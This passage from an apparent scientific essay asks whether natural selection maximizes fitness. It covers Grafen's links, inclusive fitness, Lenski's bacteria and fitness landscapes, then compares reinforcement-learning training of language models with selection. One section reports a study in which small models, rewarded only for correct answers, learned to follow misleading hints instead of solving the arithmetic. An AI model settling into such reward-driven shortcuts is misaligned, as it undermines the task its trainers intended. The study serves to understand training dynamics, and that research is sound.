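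These increases do not raise the average number of offspring, which is always exactly 1, and no type is the best for long. Only when each type makes up a third of the population does everyone do as well as possible given what the others do. Selection moves this population away from that state, and in an infinitely large population the swings would widen and go on forever. Link 3 correctly gives the change in each gene's frequency throughout, even as the population moves away from that state, so it cannot support a claim about where such changes lead.

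Okasha and Paternotte raise the same difficulty for extending the links to games. Game theorists define an endpoint of their own, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once everybody has adopted it. Under the standard equations for how strategies spread, a population does not always reach such a strategy, even when one exists and genetics creates no obstacle.

### What Grafen's condition picks out

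A population of identical but suboptimal clones, the case that Link 2 describes, stays as it is without mutation and completes the set.

| Population | At equilibrium? | Scope for selection? | Potential for selection? | Everyone optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical suboptimal clones | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sickle-cell equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All AB | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors cycle | No | Yes | Yes | No |

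Links 1 and 4 relate only the last three columns of the table and do not restrict the equilibrium column. Birch therefore concludes that Grafen's condition is neither necessary for a stable equilibrium (the sickle-cell population has one without meeting it) nor sufficient (the all-AB population meets it and then changes). So the links do not establish the endpoint claim about individuals. Ecologists want to know where populations actually stop, and populations need not stop at a point without scope or potential for selection.

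The argument is about what the links mean for biology, and none of it shows a mistake in the proofs. Birch says that heterozygote advantage is not a counterexample to the links, and Grafen, in his response to commentaries on *The formal darwinism project in outline*, rejected all claims of substantive technical error. But Grafen also wrote in 2014 that the way the links hold under heterozygote advantage seems "to contain an element of evasion" and calls their value into question.

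Grafen replies that such cases are exceptional. He thinks the links support "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", which becomes full maximization unless particular circumstances intervene. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows that those circumstances are unusual. Genes often interact in their effects on fitness, so one cannot assume that these interactions are negligible. They find it plausible that the success of research that assumes optimal behaviour shows the troublesome cases to be rare. But then the evidence for assuming optimal behaviour is the success of that research, not the links.

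Birch later suggested, more charitably, that Grafen had devised his own concept of equilibrium, defined partly by phenotypes, and had shown that the endpoint claim is true for it. Birch also withdrew his complaint that leaving out mutation is a limitation, since Grafen may have wanted results that do not depend on what mutation can supply. This reading makes the project more coherent, but whether evolution tends to reach such equilibria is still an open question.

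### The streetcar theory

Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, defended the endpoint claim about individuals in 1996 by allowing for new mutations. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before it reaches a final one. The location of the temporary stops depends on the details of the population's genetics, while the final stop depends mainly on how phenotypes affect fitness. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop. It is stable as long as A and B are the only versions of the gene, but a mutation that gave resistance to malaria without the risk of anaemia would spread, and the population would start evolving again.

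Gene duplication is one way for this to happen. Suppose a chromosome arises with A and B side by side, and a single copy of it gives a fitness of 1 whatever its partner carries. In a population with an average fitness of 0.911, it becomes about 10 per cent more common each generation at first. If it takes over completely, every individual has the best phenotype and passes it on intact. Proulx and Phillips (2006), in *Allelic Divergence Precedes and Promotes Gene Duplication*, showed that natural selection can spread new duplicates in this way once different versions of a gene have evolved at a single place on the chromosome.

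Hammerstein argued that the final stop must be a Nash equilibrium, where each individual's phenotype is the best available given the phenotypes of the others. The qualification "given the others" allows for cases like the crowded forest. Average fitness at a Nash equilibrium can be far from its maximum, or even at a minimum.

The idea builds on earlier work by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman. Their chapter *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection* (2010), first printed in 2001, presents the theory of long-term selection as a way to close the gap between studies of genes and studies of phenotypes. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman (1997) say that most of population genetics deals with short-term evolution, in which selection acts on a given set of genes. Long-term evolution also includes new mutations that disrupt one genetic equilibrium after another. If the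 endpoint claim about average fitness is about the short term and the endpoint claim about individuals is about the long term, the two no longer conflict in the sickle-cell case.

The streetcar theory describes where evolution would eventually settle, but it does not guarantee that a population gets there. Eshel and Feldman predict optimal outcomes only if selection on the trait stays the same during the slow passage from one genetic equilibrium to the next. In a newly colonized habitat, they expect a population to be near a short-term equilibrium instead. Mutation also has to supply a way past each genetic barrier. Because selection often depends on such mutations, Birch concludes that it has no tendency of its own to maximize fitness on this account. Grafen cannot use the streetcar argument to support his links, because in a model without mutation nothing moves the population away from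 the sickle-cell equilibrium.

### Strategies that no mutant can invade

Another way to decide what individuals maximize is to start from long-term stability. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, first look for the uninvadable trait, one that no mutant can displace once the whole population has it. They then look for a function of the trait that is at its maximum there. If one exists, it is the maximand.

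Their main example is altruism. Let *z* be the probability that an individual sacrifices itself, in which case it has no offspring. An individual that survives has more offspring if its neighbour is an altruist. With a baseline of 1, individual *i* with neighbour *n* has on average

*F* = (1 − *zᵢ*)(1 + *azₙ*)

offspring, before competition for places in the next generation. The number *a* measures the benefit of an altruistic neighbour. Relatedness, *R*, is the extra probability that a neighbour carries the same gene because of shared ancestry. A slight increase in *z* costs the individual 1 + *az* and brings its neighbour *a*(1 − *z*). Weighting the neighbour's gain by *R* and dividing by the average number of offspring gives the strength of selection on *z*:

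*S*(*z*) = *aR*/(1 + *az*) − 1/(1 − *z*)

Evolution stops where this is zero, at

*z*\* = (*aR* − 1) / (*a*(1 + *R*))

If *a* is 4 and *R* is 0.5, *z*\* is 1/6. If *aR* is 1 or less, no altruism evolves at all.

The maximand is the function whose slope is *S*(*z*), which integration gives as

*M*(*z*) = *R* log(1 + *az*) + log(1 − *z*)

(Lehmann and Rousset's printed equation has a minus sign before the second logarithm. This appears to be a slip, because the function would then rise with *z* throughout and would have no peak at *z*\*.)

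One can test the result by introducing rare mutants into a population where everyone has *z* = 1/6. A mutant's neighbour is another mutant half the time and an ordinary member of the population otherwise.

| Mutant's *z* | Mutant's expected offspring | Ordinary individual's expected offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never altruistic) | 1.333 | 1.389 |
| 3/8 | 1.302 | 1.389 |

Neither mutant can invade. But 1/6 doesn't maximize an individual's own number of offspring, because with its neighbour's behaviour fixed, an individual always does best at *z* = 0. It also doesn't maximize the population's average number of offspring, which would be highest, at 1.5625, if everyone had *z* = 3/8. Whether evolution has reached "the maximum" in this population therefore depends on which quantity is meant.

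This example also supports a claim about the direction of change, though on strong assumptions. Lehmann and Rousset assume that mutations have small effects and that each successful one completely replaces its predecessor before the next appears. The trait then changes at a rate proportional to *S*(*z*), so *M* rises until *z* reaches 1/6, whether the population starts above or below that value. Their model also leaves aside lasting mixtures of types, and it excludes heterozygote advantage because each individual carries only one copy of each gene.

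The maximand this approach produces may be hard to interpret. Neither logarithm in *M* corresponds to anything obvious about the altruist or its neighbour. Lehmann and Rousset accept that individuals behave as if they were maximizing *M*, but find the analogy unattractive because it is formally correct without making the biology clearer. The analogy is illuminating when costs and benefits are additive. If an individual's offspring number is the baseline minus a cost *c*(*zᵢ*) plus a benefit *b*(*zₙ*), the maximand is −*c*(*z*) + *Rb*(*z*), which a biologist would recognize as a form of inclusive fitness.

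Lehmann and Rousset also have a more pointed objection to Grafen's test for potential for selection, in which one individual changes its phenotype for one generation. An individual that switched from *z* = 1/6 to 0 while its neighbour stayed the same would raise its own offspring number from 1.389 to 1.667, so the change looks advantageous. But its descendants would often have each other as neighbours and would lose the benefit of altruism, which is why the mutant in the table fails. The test therefore does not reliably show whether a mutant will spread among relatives. Grafen's 2006 model does not cover this example, in which effects multiply, but Lehmann and Rousset make the same objection where effects add up. They accept that in populations without social interactions his maximand identifies the possible endpoints, if one ignores genetic constraints.

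### When individuals maximize their own inclusive fitness

Ecologists use the maximizing-agent analogy most ambitiously when they study social behaviour, and later work has narrowed what they can claim. *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2020) analyses populations divided into groups, with different classes of individual such as queens and workers. It starts from invasion fitness, the factor by which a rare mutant gene multiplies in each generation. A trait is uninvadable if no feasible mutant has an invasion fitness above 1.

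Invasion fitness belongs to a whole lineage of gene copies, spread over many bodies and generations. Lehmann and Rousset show that it can still be divided among the individuals whose behaviour affects it, which gives an inclusive fitness for each class of individual. Take a termite-like colony in which a queen's output is proportional to 1 + *P*, where *P* depends on her workers' behaviour. Workers have no offspring, but if a mutation raises *P* from 1 to 1.2, the colony produces 10 per cent more young males and females, and this gain counts towards the workers' inclusive fitness. At an uninvadable state, each class has the trait that maximizes its inclusive fitness given what everyone else does, however strong selection is.

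This is still a statement about the average carrier of a gene in a given class. How often a carrier has other carriers around it depends on who survived and reproduced in earlier generations, and no individual can alter that by behaving differently. So the result does not show that each animal acts as if maximizing its own inclusive fitness. Lehmann and Rousset obtain this stronger conclusion only under weak selection, where a mutant either differs very little from the rest of the population or has little effect on fitness. Relatedness then barely depends on the mutation, so one can treat it as a fixed feature of the individual's situation.

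Lehmann and Rousset regard this as a formal justification of the ecologists' habit. They compare weak selection to Newtonian mechanics, an approximation good enough to land people on the moon. Levin and Grafen, and Wild and West, take a similar position, also defending inclusive fitness as an approximation. The justification applies only at or near an uninvadable state. The basic model also assumes that the population is uniform before the mutant arrives, which excludes mixed populations like the sickle-cell one, though Lehmann and Rousset expect that an extended model could include them.

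The maximand depends on the model's assumptions. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, studied social interactions in a population divided into local groups. The individuals in their model appear to maximize a weighted average of individual fitnesses, which differs from inclusive fitness. After reviewing several such results, Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, finds no general guarantee that the analogy holds. One therefore cannot assume in advance that evolution will always produce individuals who maximize inclusive fitness.

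Birch proposes that biologists start from a particular optimization programme, rather than look for a principle that holds under almost any conditions. They could then ask which mating patterns, what mutation rate and how flexible a genetic system would lead selection to solve that programme. Where an organism has a nearly optimal trait, they can test whether those conditions held in its past.

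## Whether populations reach the maximum

A claim about the endpoint of selection describes real organisms only if populations get close to that endpoint. How often they do depends on how long selection has acted, which mutations arise and how large the population is, so theory alone cannot settle the question. Some of the best direct evidence comes from bacteria that have been evolving in a laboratory since 1988.

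### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical ancestors and fed them dilute glucose. Each day a researcher moves one per cent of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample. The frozen cells stay alive, so later generations can compete against their ancestors. If selection reliably takes populations to a maximum, it ought to do so here, because the bacteria do not mate and the researchers keep conditions as constant as they can.

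Fitness in these competitions is a ratio of growth rates. If the ancestor multiplies 30-fold, a strain with a fitness of 1.7 multiplies 30^1.7-fold, or about 324-fold. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, fitted two curves to the average fitness *w* over the first 50,000 generations, with *t* as the number of generations:

hyperbola: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)

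power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.698 | 2.252 |

Both curves flatten, but only the hyperbola has a ceiling, at a fitness of 1.7007. Under the power law, every tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.24. The power law fitted the data much better. When Wiser and his co-authors fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later gains accurately, while the hyperbola underestimated them. A power law also describes how language models improve with training.

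Whether the populations seem close to a maximum depends heavily on the curve fitted to their fitness. At 50,000 generations, the hyperbola puts the average population within 3.5 per cent of its maximum. The power law has no maximum, yet it predicts that fitness will rise by less than 2 per cent over the next 10,000 generations, so slow improvement is poor evidence that a peak is near.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions. It covered nine populations, because the standard method no longer works for the other three. Average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the hyperbola 1.3 per cent. Three of the nine had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than the ancestor's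 and were the fittest at every point tested. This suggests that the other six were limited by a slow supply of useful mutations and had not used them all up.

Fitness cannot rise forever in a genome of fixed length, because there are only finitely many sequences and one of them must be the best. The cause of a fitness curve is also hard to infer from its shape. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing rise in fitness is compatible with several explanations, including models in which mutations do not interact. But the claim that populations reach the maximum is already doubtful if they are still improving after 60,000 generations under constant conditions.

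In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues used a different kind of experiment to measure how much potential for selection was left. They inserted a piece of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of the ancestors and of bacteria from generation 50,000. In the ancestors, 0.9 per cent of these insertions gave an advantage of more than 3 per cent, and in the evolved bacteria 0.5 per cent still did. Most such insertions disable a gene, so the experiment missed many other kinds of mutation that might also help.

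Selection also still has scope to act. One population normally forms white colonies on a test plate. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025) reports that one colony out of about a hundred was red at generation 80,000, roughly half at 80,500, and all 54 at 80,767. The colour mutation doesn't affect fitness in the flasks, so it must have spread along with one or more beneficial mutations. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* (2025) records that the laboratory had frozen samples from generation 82,500 by late November 2025.

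These conclusions hold under a different measure of fitness, but which population has come furthest depends on which measure is taken as the maximand. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated the results per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but the two measures ranked the populations differently at almost every point and gave different results for which was fittest overall.

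The bacteria are also part of each other's environment. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tested five mutations that commonly spread early in the experiment, singly and in pairs, and found that their benefits often depend on how common they are. Lenski and his colleagues accept that such interactions occur, but argue that they give no reason to expect steady fitness gains relative to a distant ancestor. They think those gains are better explained by adaptation to the shared, constant part of the environment.

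### A food that only one population can use

The medium also contains citrate, added to help supply iron, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) recounts that in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to eat it, and the culture became visibly cloudier. The new food gave them a huge advantage. Yet Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 30 years.

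Citrate use may require an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time. Or the mutation may be fairly ordinary but work only in bacteria that already carry certain other mutations. To decide between these explanations, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in the successful population's history. If a rare mutation was all it took, the age of the sample should have made no difference to how likely citrate use was to evolve again.

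The population's history made a large difference. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, nor among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later generations evolved the ability significantly more often. Some mutation that arose by generation 20,000 had evidently made citrate use more likely to evolve, more than 10,000 generations before it appeared. Later genetic work found that the decisive step was a DNA duplication that put the gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

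*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* gives the general reason why history can matter in this way. Some mutations help only when certain others are already present, so later changes depend on earlier ones. Couce and his colleagues found many such cases, in which earlier mutations had made some later changes possible and ruled out others.

A population's history can also leave it worse placed to improve. One of Lenski's populations had the lowest fitness of the nine at generation 40,000. It also improved least over the next 20,000 generations, by 2.5 per cent, though one might have expected it to catch up. Lenski and his colleagues suggest that it has become stuck among genotypes with few good mutations nearby.

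The citrate case also shows that how close a population is to optimal depends on which phenotypes count as feasible. If eating citrate is feasible for all twelve populations, eleven of them have been far from optimal for decades. If it is feasible only for bacteria with the right earlier mutations, the eleven may look much closer to optimal, but only because the standard depends on which mutations they happened to acquire. Hammerstein's streetcar theory relies on new mutations to move a population on from a temporary stop, and here the wait has exceeded 80,000 generations.

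### Peaks that selection cannot find in time

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every genotype. A local peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve. The traditional worry is that a population will end on a local peak that is not the highest. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* concludes that this will probably happen on complex landscapes. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* describes a model in which evolution may miss the fittest genotype even though an uphill path leads from the original type to every peak.

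Artem Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution*, argues that on some landscapes a population cannot reach even a local peak in any feasible time. A small example shows how a climb can be needlessly long. Take three genes, each with versions 0 and 1, and order the eight genotypes from least to most fit:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, so a population can climb through them all. It then takes seven steps to reach a peak only one mutation from where it started. With 40 genes, the same pattern allows a climb of about a trillion steps.

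Most populations would find a shortcut by chance in this example. Kaznatcheev uses more intricate landscapes that also have a single peak and a short uphill route to it. Nothing about the next step distinguishes this route from the long ones, and the number of steps to the peak grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes, whether the population adopts a random beneficial mutation each time or the best one available.

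His result for landscapes with many peaks is stronger. On some of them, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. No evolutionary process, even one that sometimes moves downhill, can find a local peak quickly on all landscapes with many peaks. This second claim depends on a conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, that there is no fast general method for finding local optima.

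The theorems assume that the landscape stays fixed, and the single-peak result also assumes that mutations arise and spread one at a time. The theorems concern worst cases as the number of genes grows, so they prove only that hard landscapes exist. Kaznatcheev treats whether real organisms live on them as an open empirical question. Some landscapes are provably easy. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons showed in 2020 that if genes have two versions and interact only in pairs, with no closed loops of interaction, the number of uphill steps grows at most with the square of the number of genes.

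Another reply is that a population may not need to reach the exact peak. Suppose that every step raises fitness by at least a fraction *s*. Then a climb from fitness *f*₀ to a maximum *f*₁ can have at most

ln(*f*₁/*f*₀) / ln(1 + *s*)

steps. If the maximum is twice the starting fitness and *s* is 0.001, that is 693 steps. A population that keeps taking steps of this size must therefore soon arrive at a genotype that no single mutation can improve by 0.1 per cent. This is a useful limit on the argument, but such a genotype can still be well below the peak if thousands of smaller improvements lie ahead.

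Kaznatcheev connects his argument to Lenski's bacteria. On a hard landscape, the advantages of the available mutations must shrink as a power law rather than exponentially. The bacteria's fitness fits this pattern, but simpler accounts can also explain it. For example, Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018), in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness*, predicted adaptation in several species from a single smooth relation between phenotype and fitness. The experiment is consistent with a hard landscape but gives little reason to prefer that explanation.

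### At rest below the peak

Even on an easy landscape with unlimited time, a finite population does not stay at the peak. Mutation keeps producing inferior variants, and genetic drift, the random change in how common variants are, occasionally lets one take over. In *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) worked out the balance between selection, mutation and drift when mutations are so rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next arises.

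In a standard model with *N* individuals, each carrying one copy of every gene, a new mutation that changes the logarithm of fitness by *s* takes over with probability

*u*(*s*) = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

Dividing this by the probability for the reverse mutation gives

*u*(*s*)/*u*(−*s*) = e^(2(*N* − 1)*s*)

In a population of 1,000 with an *s* of 0.001, the beneficial change is about seven times as likely to take over as its reversal. Harmful changes can therefore still take over, but they are less likely to do so.

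Suppose also that mutation is equally likely in either direction. In the long run, the population then moves between any two genotypes equally often each way. For this to hold, the probability of finding it at genotype *g* must be

*p*(*g*) = e^(ν*F*(*g*)) / *Z*

as *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* also writes it. Here *F* is the logarithm of fitness, ν is 2(*N* − 1) in this model, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists use the same formula for the states of a system at a given temperature. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* spells out the analogy: log fitness corresponds to negative energy, and a small population corresponds to a high temperature.

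Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. If Ω(φ) of them produce phenotype φ, its probability is proportional to

Ω(φ) e^(ν*F*(φ))

A phenotype can therefore be common because it is fit or because there are many ways to make it. For example, a stretch of DNA might have 100 sites, with one of the four bases best at each site and each wrong base lowering *F* by 0.001. Only one sequence has no wrong bases, while 300 have one and 44,550 have two.

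| Population size | Average number of errors | Chance of a perfect sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.5 | less than 1 in 10³² |
| 2,500 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

With 2,500 individuals, the perfect sequence is 148 times as probable as any one sequence with a single error. But there are 300 single-error sequences, so the population is about twice as likely to have exactly one error as none. *Dynamics of Transcription Factor Binding Site Evolution* applies the same reasoning to the short stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins attach.

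Two errors lower fitness by only 0.2 per cent, whereas the 52 errors in the smallest population lower it by about 5 per cent. How close a population gets to the maximum depends on its size and on how strongly selection acts on each site, so a large population can have some traits that are almost perfect and others that are full of errors because selection on them is weaker.

Sella and Hirsh also showed that beneficial and harmful mutations take over equally often once this balance is reached. Selection is still at work, but average fitness has stopped rising. At this balance, ν times the expected value of *F* plus the entropy of the distribution *p* reaches a maximum. The entropy measures how widely *p* is spread over genotypes. *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak* calls the value at the maximum, ln *Z*, "free fitness". But this quantity belongs to a probability distribution over possible populations,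 so an individual organism could not act as if it were maximizing it.

The formula does not apply to Lenski's flasks, where several beneficial mutations often compete at once. In large populations with frequent mutation, drift matters less, but new harmful mutants appear in every generation. Some individuals are then always worse off than others, so scope for selection never disappears for long. Grafen avoids the problem by leaving mutation out of his proofs.

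### Traits that come close

Particular traits can be near their best values even if the whole organism is not. A male dung fly that mates for longer fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another female. Parker and Stuart (1976), in *Animal behaviour as a strategy optimizer*, calculated from this trade-off that he should stop after about 41 minutes, and males in the field averaged about 36.

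Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, observed a trait approach its predicted optimum. They measured how much making the proteins that digest lactose slows the growth of *E. coli*, and how much the proteins help at different lactose concentrations, then calculated the best amount of protein for each concentration. Bacteria that evolved at those concentrations reached the predicted amounts within a few hundred generations. The feasible set here is a single quantity that mutations can raise or lower. Optimizing one such quantity is much easier than finding the best genome, and the result is compatible with tens of thousands of generations of further improvement elsewhere in the genome.

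Other traits seem to miss their optimum. In the simulations of *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, mutation rates on rugged landscapes typically evolved to below the level that was best for long-term adaptation. The genetic code, which translates DNA into proteins, limits the damage from errors but could do so better. *Inclusion of the fitness sharing technique in an evolutionary algorithm* quotes Novozhilov and colleagues, who placed the code about halfway up its local fitness peak.

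This mixed record suits Birch's proposal to look for the conditions behind each nearly optimal trait. Sceptics expect optimal organisms to be rare because natural populations rarely meet those conditions. Birch reverses the argument, treating a nearly optimal trait as a sign that the conditions were met. He offers this as one potential explanation, which needs independent evidence because the reasoning would be circular if the trait's good fit were the only sign of favourable conditions.

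Fig wasps are one example of such evidence. The young wasps mate inside the fig where they hatch. If only one mother laid eggs there, her sons compete only with each other for mates, so she does best to produce very few sons. In Hamilton's simplest model, the best share of sons when *n* mothers use the same fig is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which is a quarter for two mothers and approaches a half as *n* grows. Edward Allen Herre's *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987) compared species in Panama that differ in how often mothers share a fig. Wasps came closest to the predicted ratios in the situations that their species met most often, and species used to more varied numbers of mothers adjusted their ratios more. Researchers can check how often a species faces a problem separately from the trait itself, in this case by counting the mothers in each fig.

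## How far training resembles selection

Claims about the optimal dung fly or fig wasp depend on selection having shaped these insects. Similar claims about AI models require evidence that training changes a model roughly as selection changes a population. Reinforcement learning is the closest match. A model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt (the text the model receives), and training makes well-rewarded answers more probable. One model therefore corresponds to a whole population, and the probabilities of its answers correspond to the frequencies of phenotypes. Part of this correspondence is exact, and it starts from the same covariance that Price used.

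### The policy gradient is a covariance

Write π(*a*) for the probability of answer *a* and *R*(*a*) for its reward. The expected reward is *J* = Σ π(*a*)*R*(*a*). Its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each of the model's weights, is

∇*J* = Σ *R*(*a*) ∇π(*a*) = Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) = E[*R* ∇log π]

because ∇π equals π∇log π. REINFORCE, a method that *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) credits to Williams (1992), estimates this average from sampled answers.

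The probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to zero:

E[∇log π] = Σ ∇π(*a*) = ∇1 = 0

Since the average of ∇log π is zero, the average of the product is itself a covariance:

∇*J* = Cov(*R*, ∇log π)

| Price equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|
| Individual | Sampled answer |
| Number of offspring, *w* | Reward, *R* |
| p-score, *p* | How much raising a given weight would raise the answer's log-probability |
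| Cov(*w*, *p*)/*w̄* is the change in the average p-score | Cov(*R*, ∇log π) is the slope of expected reward |

Suppose a model has one weight and two possible answers. The correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, and the wrong answer has a reward of 0. In the usual parametrization, raising the weight changes the log-probability of the correct answer at a rate of 0.8 and that of the wrong answer at a rate of −0.2. Weighted by probability, these rates average to zero, since 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2. Their covariance with reward is therefore 0.2 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.16, which equals the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the weight.

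The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that Price's covariance gives a change that has taken place, whereas the policy gradient is only a slope, which the training program multiplies by a step size to set how far each weight moves. Rewards also have no natural zero. Adding ten to every reward leaves the covariance unchanged, which is why trainers can subtract the average reward to reduce noise. If every individual in a population had ten extra offspring, the covariance would also stay the same, but gene frequencies would change more slowly because Price's equation divides the covariance by the average number of offspring.

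### Traits that hitchhike

A version of Price's equation that gives actual changes also exists for training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define ω as an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. This ratio averages to one and corresponds to relative fitness. If *s* measures some trait of an answer, the average level of the trait changes by

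Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

The second term covers any change in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for traits of the text itself, since a sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so no assumption of fair meiosis is needed. The reward does not appear in the equation and affects the result only through ω.

In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right half the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests, compared with two in three when hints were right 75 or 90 per cent of the time. When hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. This pattern fits the fact that following hints beats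 guessing among four options only when the hints are right more than 25 per cent of the time.

The final changes in hint-following came within 0.016 of those computed from the covariances. Since the equation is an identity, this agreement shows that the sampling worked and does not confirm a law of learning. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting that cannot forecast a training run, and Grafen's links have the same limitation. The comparison run without hints learned the arithmetic and answered 99 per cent of test questions correctly. A model that only follows hints that are right half the time earns about half the available reward. Some runs had therefore settled into a habit that earned far less than the same model could achieve, at least for the 100 updates of the experiment.

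Hitchhiking in training has a counterpart in Lenski's flask experiments, where a colour mutation with no effect on fitness spread alongside beneficial ones. In both cases, a trait can become common without being what the process rewards.

### From natural gradients to the replicator equation

The match with selection becomes closest for a model that is just a table. Each answer has an adjustable number *y*(*a*), called a logit, and its probability is

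π(*a*) = e^*y*(*a*) / Σ e^*y*(*b*)

The slope of expected reward with respect to the logit *y*(*a*) is π(*a*)(*R*(*a*) − *R̄*), where *R̄* is the average reward. An ordinary gradient step moves each logit in proportion to this slope.

The natural gradient, which Kakade applied to policies in 2001, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the logits. This requires dividing the ordinary gradient by a matrix *F*, the Fisher information, which for such a table is diag(π) − ππᵀ. As *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows in a short derivation, the ordinary gradient is *F* times the list of rewards. The two *F*s cancel, so each logit rises at a rate equal to its own answer's reward, apart from a constant that affects no probability. The probabilities then change according to

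dπ(*a*)/d*t* = π(*a*)(*R*(*a*) − *R̄*)

This is the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, with reward in place of fitness. An answer becomes more common if its reward is above average. The right-hand side is also the covariance between reward and a p-score that is 1 for answer *a* and 0 for all others. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) describes the Price and replicator equations as equivalent.

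Biologists and economists had found parts of this result separately. In *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, Harper (2009) credits Shahshahani with proving, for a special case, that a population following the replicator equation climbs a gradient, given a particular measure of distance between populations. That measure is the Fisher information. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin compared an older psychological model of learning with biological evolution, and gave conditions under which the learning model follows the replicator equation in continuous time.

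For such a table with fixed rewards, the claim that the average rises is true. The expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, so it keeps rising as long as any two answers with positive probability receive different rewards. Evolution lacks this guarantee partly because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, which has no equivalent in the table. Frequency dependence would remove the guarantee here too, for example if the reward came from playing against another learner. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) allows for frequency dependence and proves that the variance in fitness measures how fast the frequencies change, whether or not the average improves.

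Actual training mostly uses variants of the ordinary gradient, which is slower than the replicator equation to raise the probability of a good answer that is rare. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) that the ordinary gradient multiplies each logit's change by the answer's current probability. If a correct answer with a reward of 1 has a probability of 0.01 and everything else earns 0, the replicator equation raises its probability at a rate of 0.0099, but the ordinary gradient does so at only 0.0002. With the same step size, the ordinary gradient takes about 12 times as long to reach a probability of one half.

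The delay matters when conditions change. In one of their examples, a player has to match an opponent who shows heads in the first 40 per cent of rounds and tails after that. By the switch, ordinary gradient training has made the player so unlikely to choose tails that it is slow to adapt.

Sampling also complicates the comparison, because real training uses only a few answers at a time. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) finds that, in a model with small natural-gradient steps, the average path follows the replicator equation while individual runs vary randomly around it. This resembles genetic drift in a finite population.

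### Groups that teach nothing

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the company DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper. The program samples a group of answers to the same prompt, grades them, and gives answer *i* the advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

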